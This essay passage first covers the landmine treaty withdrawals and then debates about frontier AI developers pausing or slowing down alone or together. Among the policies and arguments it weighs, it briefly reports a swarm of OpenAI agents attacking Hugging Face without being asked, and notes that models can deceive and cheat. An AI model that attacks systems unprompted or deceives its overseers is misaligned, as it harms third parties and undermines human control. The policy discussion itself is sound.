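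The five withdrawals also came close together. The defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland announced its plans two weeks later. This could be Granovetter's cascade in reverse, with each departure making the next one easier. But all five governments faced the same threat and had watched the same war, in which both armies relied on minefields, so they might have left without one another's example. Any cascade did not reach Norway, which also borders Russia but chose to stay. Norway's border is much shorter, though, so its choice doesn't show that its neighbors were wrong to leave.

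The rules on withdrawal gave nervous governments a reason to leave early. A state's withdrawal takes effect six months after it gives notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it has to wait until the war is over. This prevents parties from dropping the ban when mines would be most useful, but it also means a government expecting an invasion has to withdraw while it is still at peace.

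Ukraine was already at war when it reached that conclusion. According to Dzheripa (2026), in *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*, President Zelenskyy signed a withdrawal law in July 2025, and his government argued that Ukraine had joined before there was any Russian aggression and that the treaty now limited its right of self-defense. Because it could not leave the treaty during the war, Ukraine says it has "suspended" its obligations. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts answer that the treaty does not permit this, according to Global Rift.

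Countries that left the treaty still had to obtain mines. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production starting in 2028. That is roughly as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty. Mines are simple and cost only about €100 each, yet Finland will have waited at least two years after leaving to receive the first ones. A state that had scrapped a more complicated weapon would probably wait much longer.

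## Should an AI developer slow down alone or only if its rivals do?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Their leaders say that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and that it could soon advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Slowing down would give safety research time to catch up. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, much as a state that disarms alone is exposed to armed neighbors.

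### Promises that depend on rivals

In January 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he replied, adding that coordination would be hard. The podcast host Liron Shapira replayed the exchange in July, after a policy lead at DeepMind mocked an OpenAI employee's support for a global slowdown. Shapira complained that nobody could tell whether Hassabis spoke for his company. The interviewer also asked only about a pause that everyone joined, so it is unclear how many holdouts Hassabis would tolerate.

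OpenAI and Anthropic have both put in writing conditions that depend on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

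Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like this would let both continue development even if their safeguards were inadequate.

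In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

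OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. In an early count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Signing required no sacrifice from the companies, so the letter is better evidence of worry than of willingness to give anything up.

### What Anthropic did alone

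*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out a plan with three steps, each needing more participants than the last. Amodei gave two reasons for the plan: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked.

The first step is for each company to let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others to do so. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because parts of such an agreement raise legal problems. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

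Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised to match the commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A unilateral step therefore drew a response within days, though the commitment was fairly easy to make and slowed nobody down much.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he proposed a law to slow it, and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) According to a passage from the essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is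 three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research how to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on everyone, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

| | What Anthropic did alone | What Amodei wants for every developer |
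|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Began working with them | A legal requirement |
| Using a new model to help build its successor | A wait of 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Training the next model | A delay of at least six weeks | Government power to halt a model that would be too hard to contain |

The second row gives a rough idea of how much caution competition discourages. Anthropic wants a law to impose a wait about four to six times as long as the 14 days it has chosen for itself. The comparison isn't exact, because Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

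Tech Trenches' skeptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it was a poor way to get rivals to follow, because Osgood's method depends on announcing each step to the other side in advance, and Anthropic first mentioned this one to investors, among the risks to its business.

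Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year. Amodei said in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

### What OpenAI offered in reply

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before building anything more powerful. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of the future by building it. They asked other developers to make the same commitment.

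OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It therefore wants a common measure and has begun with perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It promised to publish its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

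OpenAI has accepted the case for stating a threshold in advance, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI wants developers to agree on standards, whereas Amodei wants a law.

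### The quarrel over stopping unilaterally

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that opponents of a pause kept attacking a unilateral version that almost nobody wanted. He quoted the campaign group PauseAI, which said China would have to sign a treaty too. He also quoted the researcher David Krueger, who wanted company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. Alexander promised to criticize anyone who did demand a unilateral pause.

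By the autumn he thought he had found such people. In *Against SURA* he named their position "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, which Zvi quotes, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue, its employees should quit, and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it will probably fail, and wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies lead the race and use their lead to make AI safe. A call to stop unilaterally persuades only the companies and employees who worry most about safety, and if they leave, the least careful developers end up in front.

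Zvi accepts that this would happen if every careful company stopped, but he doubts that a few resignations do the same harm and thinks they obviously help raise the alarm. He also rejects the argument that building something dangerous is fine because somebody else would build it anyway, and denies that there is any consensus for stopping unilaterally.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely Plan C is to work. Suppose a worldwide pause would be safe and has a 10 percent chance of happening if the careful companies keep going. Suppose also that, without a pause, things turn out well 75 percent of the time if a careful company leads and 50 percent if a reckless one does. Keeping going then gives a 77.5 percent chance of a good outcome. Stopping is better only if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause above 55 percent, which is a large increase for one company's example to produce.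 But if the chances of a good outcome without a pause are 30 and 20 percent, stopping is better if it raises the chance of a pause above about 21 percent.

Alexander is near the optimistic end of this range. In an exchange that Zvi reprints, he gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90 percent chance of success and put the overall chance of disaster at 25 percent. Oliver Habryka, arguing with him, thought it extremely wild to expect a lead of six to twelve months to be enough to solve the problem.

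In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Under Plan C, a company races because it trusts itself more than its rivals, but its rivals can reason the same way, and then they all race. This is a good reason to distrust Plan C as a general rule. It is less helpful to a company whose rivals are already racing, because a rule that works well when everyone follows it may not work for a company that follows it alone.

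### Irving's pause and the trouble with conditional promises

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had criticized a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a frontier company announces that it has stopped work on more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

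A company that can resume training needs much less confidence that others will follow than one that stops for good, just as a state does if it can rearm. A company that pauses for two months can lose about two months of its lead. The main danger is that if it loses a small lead at the wrong time, it might never regain it.

Irving also denies that conditional promises are simply easier to get. They seem easier because a company that promises to pause if others do loses nothing until they do. But to keep the promise, the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond to one another. It may have to decide, for example, whether a rival's late release counts as a pause, or whether three companies out of four are enough. Irving thinks companies seldom act on evidence of that kind.

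He seems right about promises as vague as Hassabis's, which raise the same difficulty as the sanctions on Syria. Irving's pause doesn't avoid the problem completely, because the company must judge at the end whether anyone has followed. But a company that has paused stays stopped while it is unsure, whereas one that has made a conditional promise keeps building. A fixed end date would make the decision even easier.

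Public signatures would also reduce the ambiguity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, is collecting them for a march on Washington that it will hold only if 100,000 people sign up, according to Alexander. Developers could likewise settle the terms of a pause, then sign a pledge to begin it once certain named rivals have signed. The main difficulty would then be negotiating those terms, which is why Irving favors letting one company begin on its own.

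### Which game the developers are in

If Hassabis meant what he said, he is in an assurance game, since he would rather pause with everyone else than race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the same is true of states. A government might race for superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage. But rivals who expect the same have a reason to attack before it succeeds, and racing makes it more likely that nobody can control the result. States that care most about survival should therefore prefer joint restraint. The argument works if governments believe the danger is real, but the Trump administration has favored light regulation and a lead over China.

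Amodei's position is harder to classify. He opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI would bring great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused too. Zvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, he would reject a pause no matter how many others joined, though he might still be willing to slow down if others did.

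An older formal model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how the size of a lead matters. Teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows the team down by the same amount. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

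Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, so it has no reason to overtake as long as *es* is at most 0.3.

| Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
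|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Amodei's view of China resembles the case in the first row. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes will limit how much democracies can slow down. If the rivals are less hostile, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the follower would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly. Reducing hostility could therefore make AI safer even if the companies agreed on nothing else.

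Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can grow as more teams join, and that it grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This second finding is a reason to worry about OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity figures, since a company that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and OpenAI wants to publish the figures to make an agreement possible. The model also assumes that a single winner gets everything, which exaggerates the pressure on companies that could share a market.

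### Who would have to take part

The danger from AI depends on who stays out of a slowdown as well as on who joins, as with whaling in Schelling's example. Four careful companies would not protect anyone from a disaster that a fifth caused. This is why Hassabis's interviewer asked about every company and every country, and why so much of the argument is about China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown could also slow Chinese AI, contrary to the common assumption that China would keep its pace and take the lead. Chinese developers train on the output of American models, copy proven techniques and learn from published research. The article puts them about six to seven months behind American developers, but thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held new models back for another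 six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink American companies' lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. If ChinaTalk is right, the United States can slow down without an agreement by more than Amodei suggests. But the estimate doesn't cover a complete stop, after which Chinese developers could use existing American work to catch up and then move ahead at whatever speed they could manage alone.

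Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the leading group, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone. He also opposed exempting them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. His objection partly supports Amodei's preference for a law, though an American law would still give other countries no say.

### Whether anyone could check

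Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Zvi reports that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators could still settle simple questions, such as when Anthropic starts pretraining. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution points out that the companies keep control of the arrangement until they publish firm commitments.

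Checking on another country is harder. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the U.S. government, told Shapira that nobody has the technology yet to confirm that China has stopped. They also think the Senate would not ratify a treaty. They expect a deal only after an AI accident has killed people and frightened both governments, and they want the means to enforce it ready by then.

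One proposal would make cheating physically difficult. In October more than two dozen researchers recommended that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the idea in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The pause might last ten years, and people could go on using today's models. A few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch. But governments would also need to find and monitor the training chips already in data centers.

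### What would happen to holdouts

Unlike countries, American companies answer to a government that can make them all slow down at once. Amodei's proposed law would do this, so the companies would have little need to promise each other to slow down only if the others do. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggests that governments could also hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit the electricity and water that their data centers use.

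Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and supports three bills that would impose them. The controls would help preserve the American lead, which would give American companies more room to slow down. A penalty for holding out gives China a reason to join an agreement only if joining would end the penalty. But Amodei would keep the controls in place while the two countries negotiated, so they are not a penalty in Nordhaus's sense.

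Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban some research and track AI chips. The coalition could put increasing pressure on a country that kept building, and could use force as a last resort. The draft depends on the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to punish, first reaching an agreement with each other.

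In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centers. The threat applies to every state from the start, so no state has to wait for a certain number of others to join. But a state has to know what its rival is building before it can respond, and a mistaken attack on a data center could start a war.

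### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argues that if American companies slow down, adversaries that don't share their worries will catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, saying that if they didn't, their talk of safety was a bid for rules to protect them from competitors. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets his challenge, but it may be too short to convince him.

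Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to companies. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but a company can sincerely worry and still favor rules that benefit it.

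Others think slowing down would make AI less safe. An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that safety researchers need capable models to study, and that they achieved little before 2020, when they had none. Amodei thinks this objection was sound in 2023, but that today's models are good enough at deceiving, cheating and acting on their own for researchers to learn a great deal from them. If so, the objection now applies mainly to a very long pause.

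A company that gives up its lead now can't use it to pause later, when the danger may be greater and a pause more useful. Alexander's Plan C relies on this argument, but it assumes that the leader will recognize the right moment and be willing to stop. A delay also means that people wait longer for new medicines. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

### What would settle these questions

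The leaders of each company could say publicly whether they would pause if all their rivals did, and their boards could sign a promise to do so. The promise would be most informative if it took effect automatically once the others had signed, because a company that preferred to race would then risk having to pause if it signed.

The first test of whether others follow will come in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to start pretraining. If OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI has delayed a training run by then and gives Anthropic's delay as a reason, Irving's case will be much stronger. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that new models from OpenAI and Google appeared in November, but these releases are little evidence either way because the companies had probably trained the models before they knew of the delay. If nobody follows, that will count against small, poorly advertised delays more than against the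 longer public pause that Irving proposes.

If American companies start holding models back for longer, that will test ChinaTalk's estimate. Chinese models should stay about six or seven months behind if following the leader matters as much as ChinaTalk estimates. If they catch up quickly, Amodei will have been right to treat the American lead as the limit on a slowdown.

The case for any slowdown also depends on what companies do with the time. Anthropic could let its evaluators report what improved between November and January, and whether those improvements would have happened anyway.
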